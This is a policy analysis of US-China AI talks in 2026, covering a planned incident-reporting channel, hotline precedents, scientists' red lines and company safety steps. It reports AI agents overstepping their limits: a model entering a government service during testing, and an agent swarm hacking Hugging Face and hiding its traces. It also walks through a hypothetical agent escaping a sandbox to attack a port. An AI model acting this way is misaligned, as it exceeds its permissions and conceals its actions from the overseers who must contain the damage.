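Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue, The Straits Times reported. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

Such an exchange could be modest. Testers could, for example, explain how they check whether a model can break into a computer network, without handing over the model or its test results. Each government might then catch dangers it would otherwise have missed, and the two would have a common basis for discussing them. But neither would have to test anything or hold back a model that failed.

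Bessent described the exchange as an expectation, and neither September text had mentioned testing. He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, whose interests "will not always coincide", and said he wanted to build a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". Reciprocity could be hard to achieve in testing, because the American developers with the strongest models have the most to teach and, as critics of the talks point out, would also lose the most from an exchange.

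### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI from each president. Xi said the two countries should strengthen "communication and coordination" against the security risks of AI and make sure it always remains under human control. Trump called for more cooperation in areas "such as farm products, energy and super intelligence".

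According to Xinhua, the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xinhua reported what each president wanted on AI, but no agreement. Trump grouped AI with farm products and energy, which suggests that he had business in mind at least as much as safety. He spoke against global rules for AI the same day.

Bessent described a more substantial result in a CNBC interview the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), and he counted this among the trip's major achievements. Some press reports used the phrase "minimum guardrails", which does not appear in Xinhua's account.

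The two accounts are compatible, because Xi's call for human control could easily include military systems. But Xinhua did not mention armed forces in connection with AI, and the AsiaOne report relies on Bessent's word and cites no joint text. After the Lima meeting in 2024, by contrast, both governments included the pledge on nuclear weapons in their own published summaries. The Shenzhen understanding is therefore best treated as Bessent's description of a conversation until Beijing confirms it in similar words.

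Neither account mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue in November or any exchange of testing methods. It is unclear from them whether delegations met that month, or whether the two governments counted the presidents' conversation as the promised "next exchange". Counting it would have fit the September wording, but a few sentences between presidents can't replace a technical meeting.

### Humans in military decisions

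The Lima pledge concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, the understanding also covers conventional attacks and perhaps cyber operations. That would partly answer McGuire's doubt that the two governments would accept such a limit on anything except nuclear weapons.

Its scope is unclear, however, because Bessent described it in several ways in the same interview. He first said that humans should take part in "any" military decision that AI makes. He then said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the last would let a commander approve an operation and leave thousands of later choices to machines.

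"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which the two governments used in Lima. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target that an AI system picked is involved in the decision but may have little control over it. Bessent also didn't mention any way for either side to check what the other's armed forces do.

Each country had already said something similar. A 2023 Pentagon directive required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but did not ban autonomous weapons. China told a UN meeting in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. Neither military would have to change much to comply with the loosest version of the Shenzhen understanding.

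The commitment could still be useful. If an autonomous system attacked a ship, each government would have grounds to demand that the other name the officer who had authorised the operation. This would work only if China accepted that it had made the commitment, so a shared text matters.

Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the understanding. In the same interview, he called the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He said the two presidents had not discussed the spying allegations surrounding Nvidia.

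### Why the Treasury runs the talks

Finance and trade officials probably run the AI dialogue because they already had a channel that worked. When the two countries reached a tariff deal in May 2025, they agreed that Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, would continue the negotiations with He Lifeng, who represented China, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win*. The teams had held eight rounds of talks by September 2026, compared with one in the Biden administration's separate AI channel.

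The arrangement has advantages that the Geneva talks lacked. Bessent and He can take a proposal directly to their presidents, as they did with the incident channel. They meet often enough to return to an unfinished subject, and their other business gives them a reason to keep meeting.

The Treasury's influence over technology policy towards China may also grow. In the DigiChina forum, Cory Combs of the consultancy Trivium China notes that Bessent will chair the Board of Investment, which could shape what counts as "sensitive" technology in practice. Combs thinks the Treasury puts national security first but is slower than other departments to dismiss the economic benefits of Chinese investment. He calls AI an obviously sensitive field, so the board is unlikely to open American AI companies to Chinese investors. Even so, Bessent will be responsible both for warning China about AI dangers and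 for deciding which Chinese investments to welcome.

One drawback of this arrangement is a lack of technical expertise. The Treasury does not test models for dangerous abilities, and trade negotiators have little reason to know how a model might deceive its testers. They would need help from CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. China's trade team would also need help from its science ministry, its internet regulator and the laboratories that run tests. The September announcements did not assign any of these bodies a role.

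Commerce also has its own China policy. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened the rules on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent had earlier spoken of differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, but he told CNBC that all officials were "committed to following President Trump's instructions". A Chinese negotiator might reasonably wonder how much Bessent can promise for the rest of the government.

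The AI talks also share a timetable with an unstable trade truce. In September the presidents extended the truce by only two months, according to ABC News, and left the tariff cuts for a later meeting. If the truce collapsed, either government could cancel the next round of consultations, which would leave the AI dialogue without a scheduled meeting. Either side could also delay work on the incident channel to seek concessions on tariffs or rare earths.

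A separate channel would not necessarily be safer. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan, although the talks had nothing to do with Taiwan. Trade is one of the few subjects that both presidents want to keep discussing, so linking AI talks to it probably protects them more than a specialised forum would. It may be better to keep Bessent and He in charge and create a permanent group of technical experts under them that can keep meeting when the trade talks stall.

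### Real change or summit theatre

Many observers were unimpressed. Trivium China titled its piece on the May meeting *This state visit could have been an email* (2026). The Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT, found in *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing yields modest results* (2026) that technology had stayed "largely on the back burner" in Beijing. After Xi's visit to Washington, ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) carried a report that the visit had been "marked more by pomp than substance".

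Considerable evidence supports these critics. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails even as he agreed to the incident channel. In six months, the two governments did not publish a definition of an incident or a list of the people who would attend the dialogue. Announcing talks required little of either president, and both had reasons to do it. Trump could show that he was managing a danger many voters worried about, without restricting American companies, and Xi could appear as the responsible leader of an equal power.

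Before the September summit, *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, proposed the stricter standard of judging the summit by Chinese actions and ignoring the "optics". That standard is sensible if it applies to both countries. So far, neither has said that the talks changed how it tests, releases or uses an AI system.

The case for a real change is that the two governments have now described their AI talks in almost identical words, which they did not do after Woodside or Geneva, and that they held a first session before their presidents announced the dialogue. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said in an Associated Press story that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggests an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

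The Trump administration's position has changed most. In early 2025 its members showed little interest in continuing Biden's talks, and its May fact sheet omitted AI. By November its Treasury secretary was giving speeches about comparing tests with China and was presenting an understanding on military AI as a major achievement. China's position has also changed, but less, because Xi had already agreed to AI talks with Biden. Its main change was to accept a dialogue about risks without first obtaining relief from export controls.

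The timing of the November chip rule is some evidence that this acceptance was more than a gesture. The United States tightened its controls on a Monday, and on Thursday Xi still called for closer coordination on AI risks. Chinese leaders evidently did not consider the rule a reason to drop the subject. A sceptic could reply that the dialogue is easy to continue because it has required so little of either side.

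The two governments' willingness to talk looks real, and more durable than in 2024, because the talks now have senior sponsors and a regular venue. There is much less evidence that the talks have made AI safer. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.

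## The planned channel for reporting AI incidents

Officials still have to design the incident channel that Trump and Xi promised in September. Treasury Secretary Bessent first described it as a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026). In November he described a narrower version, in which either government could quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

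The September description covers more cases than the November version. Criminals who attacked American hospitals with a downloaded Chinese model would threaten US national security, but Beijing might reply that a model anyone can copy is no longer China's. Incidents that begin in other countries would also fall outside the November version. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), Christian Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing catastrophic risks, imagined China learning that a system built in a third country was accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. He thought Beijing and Washington might then have only minutes to act together.

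Neither version would limit what either country builds. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other so that neither starts a conflict by mistake. It has no enforcement or verification.

### What the governments have not published

A week after Bessent's November speech, the public did not know who would staff the channel, what would qualify as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments also have not said what they must disclose in an alert.

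The threshold for reporting is probably the hardest of these to settle. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported that the New York talks had also covered early warnings of potential threats, which suggests some alerts might come before anyone is harmed. Such a low threshold would produce many more messages than one limited to national security emergencies.

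A case from the spring of 2026 shows how awkward the definition could be. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recounts a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to produce an intelligence report. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces hurriedly prepared to intercept the ship. This serious incident involved an American model and could have led to fighting with China, but no Chinese computer was involved, and the Pentagon seems very unlikely to volunteer the story to Beijing.

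Staffing is also unsettled. The Treasury negotiated the channel, but the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency deal with most serious computer intrusions in the United States. The channel may also overlap with the planned memorandum on military crisis communications. If an AI agent got into a naval logistics system, officials would have to work out which line to use during the incident.

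### An escaped agent, step by step

Suppose at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a company in San Francisco is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own. The task is a hacking exercise inside a sealed network. The agent finds a route to the internet and breaks into the servers of a port operator in Ningbo, where it is 6 p.m. Its activity crashes the program that schedules the cranes. A Chinese naval fleet also has its headquarters in Ningbo.

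Parts of this have already happened elsewhere. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health insurance statistics. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

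The company first has to notice the strange traffic. A monitoring program might flag it within minutes, or nobody might read the logs until Monday. According to accounts of the Hugging Face investigation, the agents tried to hide what they had done, so a company can't count on finding obvious evidence. The company may also see only an IP address and need hours to learn that the server belongs to a Chinese port. If the port's engineers find the intruder first, the first message between the governments will probably be a complaint from Beijing.

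The next step is for the company to tell its own government, but the law gives it little reason to do so quickly. At the start of 2026, no general federal law required an American developer to report that its model had broken into someone else's computers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

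California's law on frontier models, which took effect in January 2026, gave large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counted only if someone was hurt or killed. A stalled port would probably not qualify unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe. Even a prompt report would go to the state, and a state official would have to pass it on to the federal government.

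The company's lawyers might advise waiting, because an early admission could lead to lawsuits or a criminal investigation. But a company that expects the story to come out has a reason to tell officials first.

Rules in force since November 2025 give most Chinese companies four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident to the internet regulator, but the rules mainly concern damage to the company's own network. A Chinese developer whose agent had damaged an American port might also fear punishment for embarrassing the state. Party and security officials could quickly get the facts from the company once they knew to ask.

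Suppose the White House learns of the break-in by Saturday noon. Officials have to decide whether to notify Beijing, and several agencies may object. The FBI may want to protect an investigation. An intelligence agency may already be spying on the same port and fear that an alert would lead Chinese engineers to its software. Someone will also point out that the crash might go unexplained if Washington keeps quiet. Without an agreed threshold, the easiest decision is to wait for more facts, but the longer officials wait, the more their eventual message will look like an excuse.

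Meanwhile, Chinese investigators are trying to establish who was behind the intrusion. They can trace it to an American data centre fairly easily, but they can't determine from the data whether anyone in Washington ordered it, and a navy town is a plausible target for American spies. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two governments still lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, which makes a wrong guess more likely.

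A good alert would give the investigators details to check, such as the times of entry, the internet addresses the agent used and the digital fingerprints of any files it left behind. If these matched the port's own records, Beijing would know that Washington was telling the truth about what had happened. But Beijing could not confirm that the break-in was an accident, because a government that had planned the operation could supply the same details.

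The last step is the reply, in which a Chinese duty officer should at least confirm receipt and say when a fuller answer will come. Both sides then have work to do, because the company can shut the agent down in San Francisco but only the port can remove whatever the agent left in Ningbo. However, the duty officer may not have the authority to answer until senior leaders decide what the incident means. Beijing could also accept the warning in private and denounce the United States in public, which would make American officials less willing to send another.

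### What made the Cold War agreements work

*Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) recounts how poor communication made the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 more dangerous. The Soviet embassy in Washington depended on a telegraph company's courier. According to Ruhl, Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin later recalled praying that the courier would not stop to chat with a girl on the way.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link in June 1963. It carried written messages between teleprinters, not the voice calls that films usually show. Each side wrote in its own language, which left time for careful translation, and neither leader had to react to the other's tone of voice. Operators tested the line every hour, often with passages from literature.

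Leaders first used the Washington-Moscow hotline in a major crisis during the Six-Day War of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that the US aircraft heading towards the area were only going to investigate. His message had much the same purpose as an AI incident alert, which is to give an innocent explanation for something alarming that the other side can already see.

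The hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union did not require either country to send a message. In the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. They also had to notify each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference, and to announce missile launches that would cross their borders in the other's direction. Including unexplained incidents was useful because a government could report one before it understood what had happened.

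Two accidents in 1986 show how much the scope of a reporting agreement can matter. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April, Moscow kept quiet until Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. When a fire broke out in October on a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles near Bermuda, Mikhail Gorbachev informed President Ronald Reagan within about a day. The 1971 agreement covered weapons but not power stations. Soviet leaders had probably also learned from the international anger over Chernobyl not to stay silent. An AI accident is likely to begin in a civilian company, so an agreement limited to military systems would probably not cover it, just as the 1971 agreement did not cover Chernobyl.

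The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 because their warships had been harassing and sometimes hitting each other. The agreement set rules for safe distances, banned mock attacks and gave commanders agreed signals. Naval officers handled complaints through their attachés and reviewed the year's encounters at regular meetings, where they could argue about a near miss as a matter of seamanship. Dangerous encounters became less common, though better relations in the 1970s were part of the reason.

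Ruhl would combine these ideas in an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement". Besides reporting accidents, each country might give notice of major training runs or new AI-enabled weapons, much as the 1971 agreement required notice of missile launches. A US government commission on AI had already suggested adapting the 1972 naval agreement to autonomous systems, and Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, has praised that agreement as a model. Notice of training runs would be much harder to agree on than notice of accidents, because a rival would learn when to expect a stronger model.

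### Calls that Beijing did not take

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and a military telephone link since 2008. An earlier article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, noted that Beijing rarely uses such links when a crisis breaks out.

On 1 April 2001, a US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing on the island. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral who knew Chinese commanders personally, spent hours trying to get senior officials to take a call. In February 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister. Beijing refused, and later said the shootdown had spoiled the atmosphere for talks.

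The most discouraging precedent for an AI channel dates from 1999, when American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident. Lim and Kok point out that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts afterwards. The US was calling to explain its own mistake, as it would be in the Ningbo case. Beijing did not want to hear the explanation, and many people in China never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

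The silence has several common explanations. Chinese officials may be afraid to speak before the leadership has settled on a position. Beijing also cuts contacts to show displeasure. And Chinese officers have long argued that crisis lines encourage the United States to take risks with its ships and planes near China's coast, by making those risks seem safer. This objection has less force for AI, because an AI agent's escape would not be deliberate, unlike a patrol that Washington chose to send. The fear of speaking too early may be worse for AI, since few officials will feel qualified to judge a technical claim about a model.

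The military link between the two countries has had some success. In 2020, American officials learned that the Chinese military seriously feared a surprise US attack before the US election. General Mark Milley reportedly used the link to reassure his Chinese counterpart, telling him he would call ahead of time if an attack were coming. The call succeeded partly because it came before any clash, when neither country had yet blamed the other in public.

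These cases suggest that the AI channel should carry written messages to an office staffed at all hours. A minister can refuse a telephone call, but a written message still arrives, and technicians can start checking it while the leadership decides what to say. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University's CISS, told Lim and Kok that the channel would need designated contact points, incident categories and emergency procedures. The categories would make it easier for a junior official to send or acknowledge a routine notice without treating it as a political decision. These measures would remove some of the excuses for not replying, though they would not make a government read a message in good faith.

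### Objections to the channel

AI systems often behave oddly in testing, and if one government reported every case, the other would soon start ignoring its messages. Classifying incidents would also help prevent this. Minor cases could go into a monthly summary, and the urgent line could be reserved for cases where an agent is still active or has damaged something important. Some false alarms are worth accepting, because a mistaken warning usually wastes a few hours of officials' time, while a failure to warn could leave Beijing believing it was under attack.

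A more serious objection is that alerts would disclose weaknesses. To explain how the agent got into the port, Washington might have to describe a software flaw that also exists in American ports. Chinese rules already require makers of network products to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and American officials suspect that Chinese intelligence benefits from these reports. An alert would also reveal that an American model could find the flaw without help.

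Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that do not reveal sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. The first alert about Ningbo could list the affected machines and explain how to stop the agent, but leave out how it escaped in San Francisco. This would work for the first few hours, but the port's engineers would then need to know about the flaw to fix it, and the US government would have to choose between keeping it secret and helping to repair the damage.

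Governments could also use the channel to make accusations. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk centres for messages about cyber incidents. In October 2016 the Obama administration used that link to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. Moscow received the message, but it was more a threat than a report of an accident, and Russia continued to deny responsibility. Washington and Beijing already accuse each other of hacking, and if they filled an AI channel with such complaints, it would soon stop being useful for admitting mistakes.

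As Bessent described the channel in November, each government would report incidents involving its own models. This is a partial answer, because a victim would still need some way to ask about an intrusion. The governments could allow neutral questions through the channel, such as whether the other side knows of an agent using a given internet address, and send formal accusations through their embassies.

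Deception is harder to rule out. The Washington Times (2020) reported fears among foreign policy specialists and military and intelligence officials that new crisis lines with China could become tools of attack or deception. A state could hack a rival and then claim that an experiment had gone wrong. Supporters can fairly answer that a state could tell the same lie through any embassy, and that the receiver need not lower its defences in response to a message. Each repeated "accident" at a military site would also be less believable than the last.

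Manoj Harjani, a researcher at RSIS in Singapore, thinks the channel is easily achievable but questions whether the two governments will use it effectively. Another weakness, which Lim and Kok identify, is that the plan does not involve the private sector. Stanciuc cites a Nikkei report from before the September talks that the American side meant to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, but the announced agreement did not include this.

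Washington could fix its half of the channel without China's consent by requiring developers to report serious incidents to one federal office within hours. Such a requirement would have to overcome the administration's dislike of new rules. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has already warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. A domestic reporting law is far from global governance, but companies that oppose one could still use his argument against it.

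There is little proof that even well-designed hotlines work. *Call me maybe*, a research report on crisis hotlines, found little empirical evidence and high uncertainty about their effectiveness. Most crisis messages are secret, and nobody can know how the 1967 crisis would have gone without the hotline. The case for the AI channel is mainly that it demands little of either country. Neither has to give up a capability, and Sun argues that they need only recognise shared vulnerabilities, without first trusting each other.

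### What a test exercise would show

The two governments could find many of these faults before a real incident by running a simple exercise. Washington would send Beijing a message, clearly marked as a test, about an invented break-in at a Chinese port. The message would arrive at night during a Chinese public holiday. Observers would time how long Beijing took to acknowledge the message and get it to someone with authority to answer, and they would check whether technical staff could match the details to sample logs. Beijing would then send its own test during Thanksgiving.

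Each country should also test the domestic half of the channel. A developer could report a mock escape without warning officials in advance, and the organisers could record which agency picked up the report and how many hours it took to draft an alert. Neither government would have to show the other its results. I expect this half to produce the more embarrassing findings in Washington, because no single office there is clearly responsible for the problem.

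Regular tests would also help officers on both sides get to know each other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), specialists at the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". Officers who exchange routine messages every week learn each other's vocabulary and notice when a contact has changed jobs.

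A failed test of the channel would be more informative than a successful one. If nobody answered a harmless message sent on a holiday, a frightening one would probably go unanswered too. A quick reply would show only that the equipment and staff were ready, and in 2001 and 2023 Chinese leaders chose not to talk even though the telephones worked.

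## Safety exchanges between scientists and companies

The incident channel would carry warnings after an AI system had caused trouble. Scientists from the two countries have concentrated on preventing such trouble, and they kept meeting in 2025, when the governments held no AI talks. A few AI companies have sent staff to these meetings. The scientists have agreed on much more than the governments have, which is easier for them because they sign only for themselves.

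### The scientists' red lines

The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which the non-profit Safe AI Forum hosts with Chinese and Western partners. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four meetings between 2023 and 2025. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023 with Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu.

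The Oxford group asked governments to define "red lines" and to require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, including all its copies. Developers would also have to convince regulators, both during training and before release, that their most advanced models would not cross the lines, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

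In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines prohibiting AI systems that could copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. By 2026, models from both countries could already help conduct cyberattacks by finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks.

Six months later, in Venice, the scientists shifted their focus from prohibitions to institutions. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) urged states to support AI safety institutes, prepare jointly for emergencies and fund research into verification, so that outsiders could check developers' and governments' claims about their systems.

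The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai in July 2025 and dealt with models that deceive the people testing or supervising them. The signatories, who included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, wrote that some existing systems had shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' controls. They made three demands:

- governments should require developers to test advanced models rigorously before release and monitor them afterwards
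- countries should agree on red lines whose observance others can verify, with an international body to coordinate the standards
- researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, instead of adding safeguards to finished ones

After the discussions in Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. The executives in Beijing included Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The organisers reported that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" in Beijing, but did not report any promises to act.

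Some signatories work for companies that would have to obey the rules. Zhipu's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, Zhipu's chief scientist signed in Venice, and a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun signed in Shanghai. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed in both Venice and Shanghai. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot is on the lists. A researcher's signature is weak evidence of what the employer will do, though a chief executive who signs a call for red lines may face questions if the company later crosses one.

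### From unofficial talks to official texts

The Track 2 dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua focuses on national security. It had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua University's CISS. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that two private funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for meetings in neutral countries. The participants found early on that they lacked shared definitions of basic terms, so they wrote a glossary and published it in August 2024.

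Of the ideas discussed in these talks, human control of nuclear weapons is the most likely to have moved into an official text. Brookings (2025) lists it among the points the two teams agreed on and notes that Biden and Xi endorsed it in Lima. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* goes further and credits five years of the dialogue with laying the groundwork for that decision.

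The order of events fits that claim, but Brookings has an interest in making it. The Pentagon had adopted the principle by 2022, so American officials did not need to learn it from the dialogue. The talks may have had more influence in Beijing, where experts could tell officials that the Americans were serious and that the idea was not a trick. This influence is plausible, but the public evidence does not prove it. Sullivan declined to explain why China changed its position, and neither government credited the talks in its summary of the meeting.

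A second candidate is Xi's phrase about keeping AI "under human control". Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Xi used it at the White House a day after Bengio told the UN Security Council much the same. But Xi did not need to borrow the phrase. Tsinghua CISS quotes the same wording from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. It also appears in ethical norms for AI that an expert committee under China's science ministry published in 2021, two years before the first IDAIS meeting.

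Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who has signed three IDAIS statements, chaired that committee. This suggests another kind of influence, in which the same people advise the Chinese government and attend the international meetings. Xue, Yao and another IDAIS signatory, Zeng Yi, also help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, according to MIRI. China launched the association five months after the Venice statement called for safety institutes, but Britain, the United States and several other countries had already set up institutes that China could copy.

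These advisers can explain foreign concerns in Beijing and Chinese concerns abroad, but they need permission to do much more. Kyle Chan of Brookings argues in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that an official dialogue matters because it gives Chinese participants a "green light from the top".

### Company contacts in 2026

Chinese and American AI companies have had much less contact on safety than scientists have. The closest thing to a company exchange in 2026 went through Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. In October, its staff visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff on China's approach. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has also taken part in discussions hosted by Concordia.

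Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia's international work, said American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow development if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. Evidently even specialists at a leading American developer lacked good information about their Chinese counterparts. Concordia can help provide it, but it does not build frontier models and cannot make commitments on behalf of Moonshot or DeepSeek.

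Singapore offers a neutral place for company researchers to meet. More than 100 experts from 11 countries worked out shared research priorities there in 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, and Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists a Huawei researcher. These meetings produce lists of problems to study but do not require companies to compare unreleased models.

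US export law is one reason for the distance. It can cover technical information as well as goods, and Zhipu and Huawei are both on the Entity List. An American engineer who privately explained controlled technology to either company could break the law, but the rules generally exempt published information. The easiest way for companies to share a safety method is therefore to publish it, which also makes it available to everyone else.

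### What Chinese companies have promised and done

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and be more open about what their models can and cannot do. The commitments are voluntary, and the alliance set no penalties for breaking them.

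*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) traces the commitments to a think tank under China's industry ministry. Wei Kai, who directs the think tank's AI institute and chairs the alliance's general working group, signed the Shanghai statement seven months later. A Chinese company may find it harder to ignore a promise that a ministry cares about. But the same ministry also wants the industry to grow quickly, and outsiders have few ways to check which aim prevails.

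The most detailed Chinese risk framework came from a research institute, Shanghai AI Lab, rather than a company. The lab published it with Concordia in July 2025. The framework sets two thresholds for each danger, a yellow line for early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk. The lab tested Chinese and American models against it and found none over a red line, but could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

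Developers themselves have published less. In May 2024, Zhipu joined American companies in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, which required signatories to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Zhipu missed that deadline. DeepSeek published safety results for its R1 model in the journal *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model, which was useful to other researchers but too late to help anyone decide whether to release the weights.

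Moonshot took a more concrete step in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before training the model, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error. It kept general coding material. The company said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026).

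Moonshot measured the effect of cutting Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills by training a similar version without the cuts and giving both versions its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
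| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They also lowered its score from above that of DeepSeek's open-weight model to below it, so Moonshot met its stated aim on this test. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as the one Moonshot had published three months earlier. Much of the ability to attack code evidently comes with a general ability to write and understand it.

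The limit Moonshot aims to stay within can also rise. If a competitor releases open weights that are better at hacking, Moonshot can release an equally capable model without extending the frontier. Two companies that both followed this rule would stop raising the limit for each other, but a single company that ignored it would raise the limit for everyone.

Filtering training material is harder to undo than teaching a finished model to refuse. A user with the weights can often train away a refusal and recover knowledge that is still in the model, but has to supply any knowledge the model never learned. A capable group could still supply knowledge of hacking, because plenty of material on it is public.

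Regulation may have influenced the decision. About a week before the release, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. Moonshot must have made most of its training choices before then, though it may have known what regulators were planning. Whatever its motive, Moonshot gave up performance that some customers would have wanted and published how much it gave up.

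### How American practice compares

Leading American developers have published more about their safety rules. By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had frameworks describing which dangerous abilities they test for and what precautions they will take if a model has them. They also give government testers access to some models before release. For example, the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

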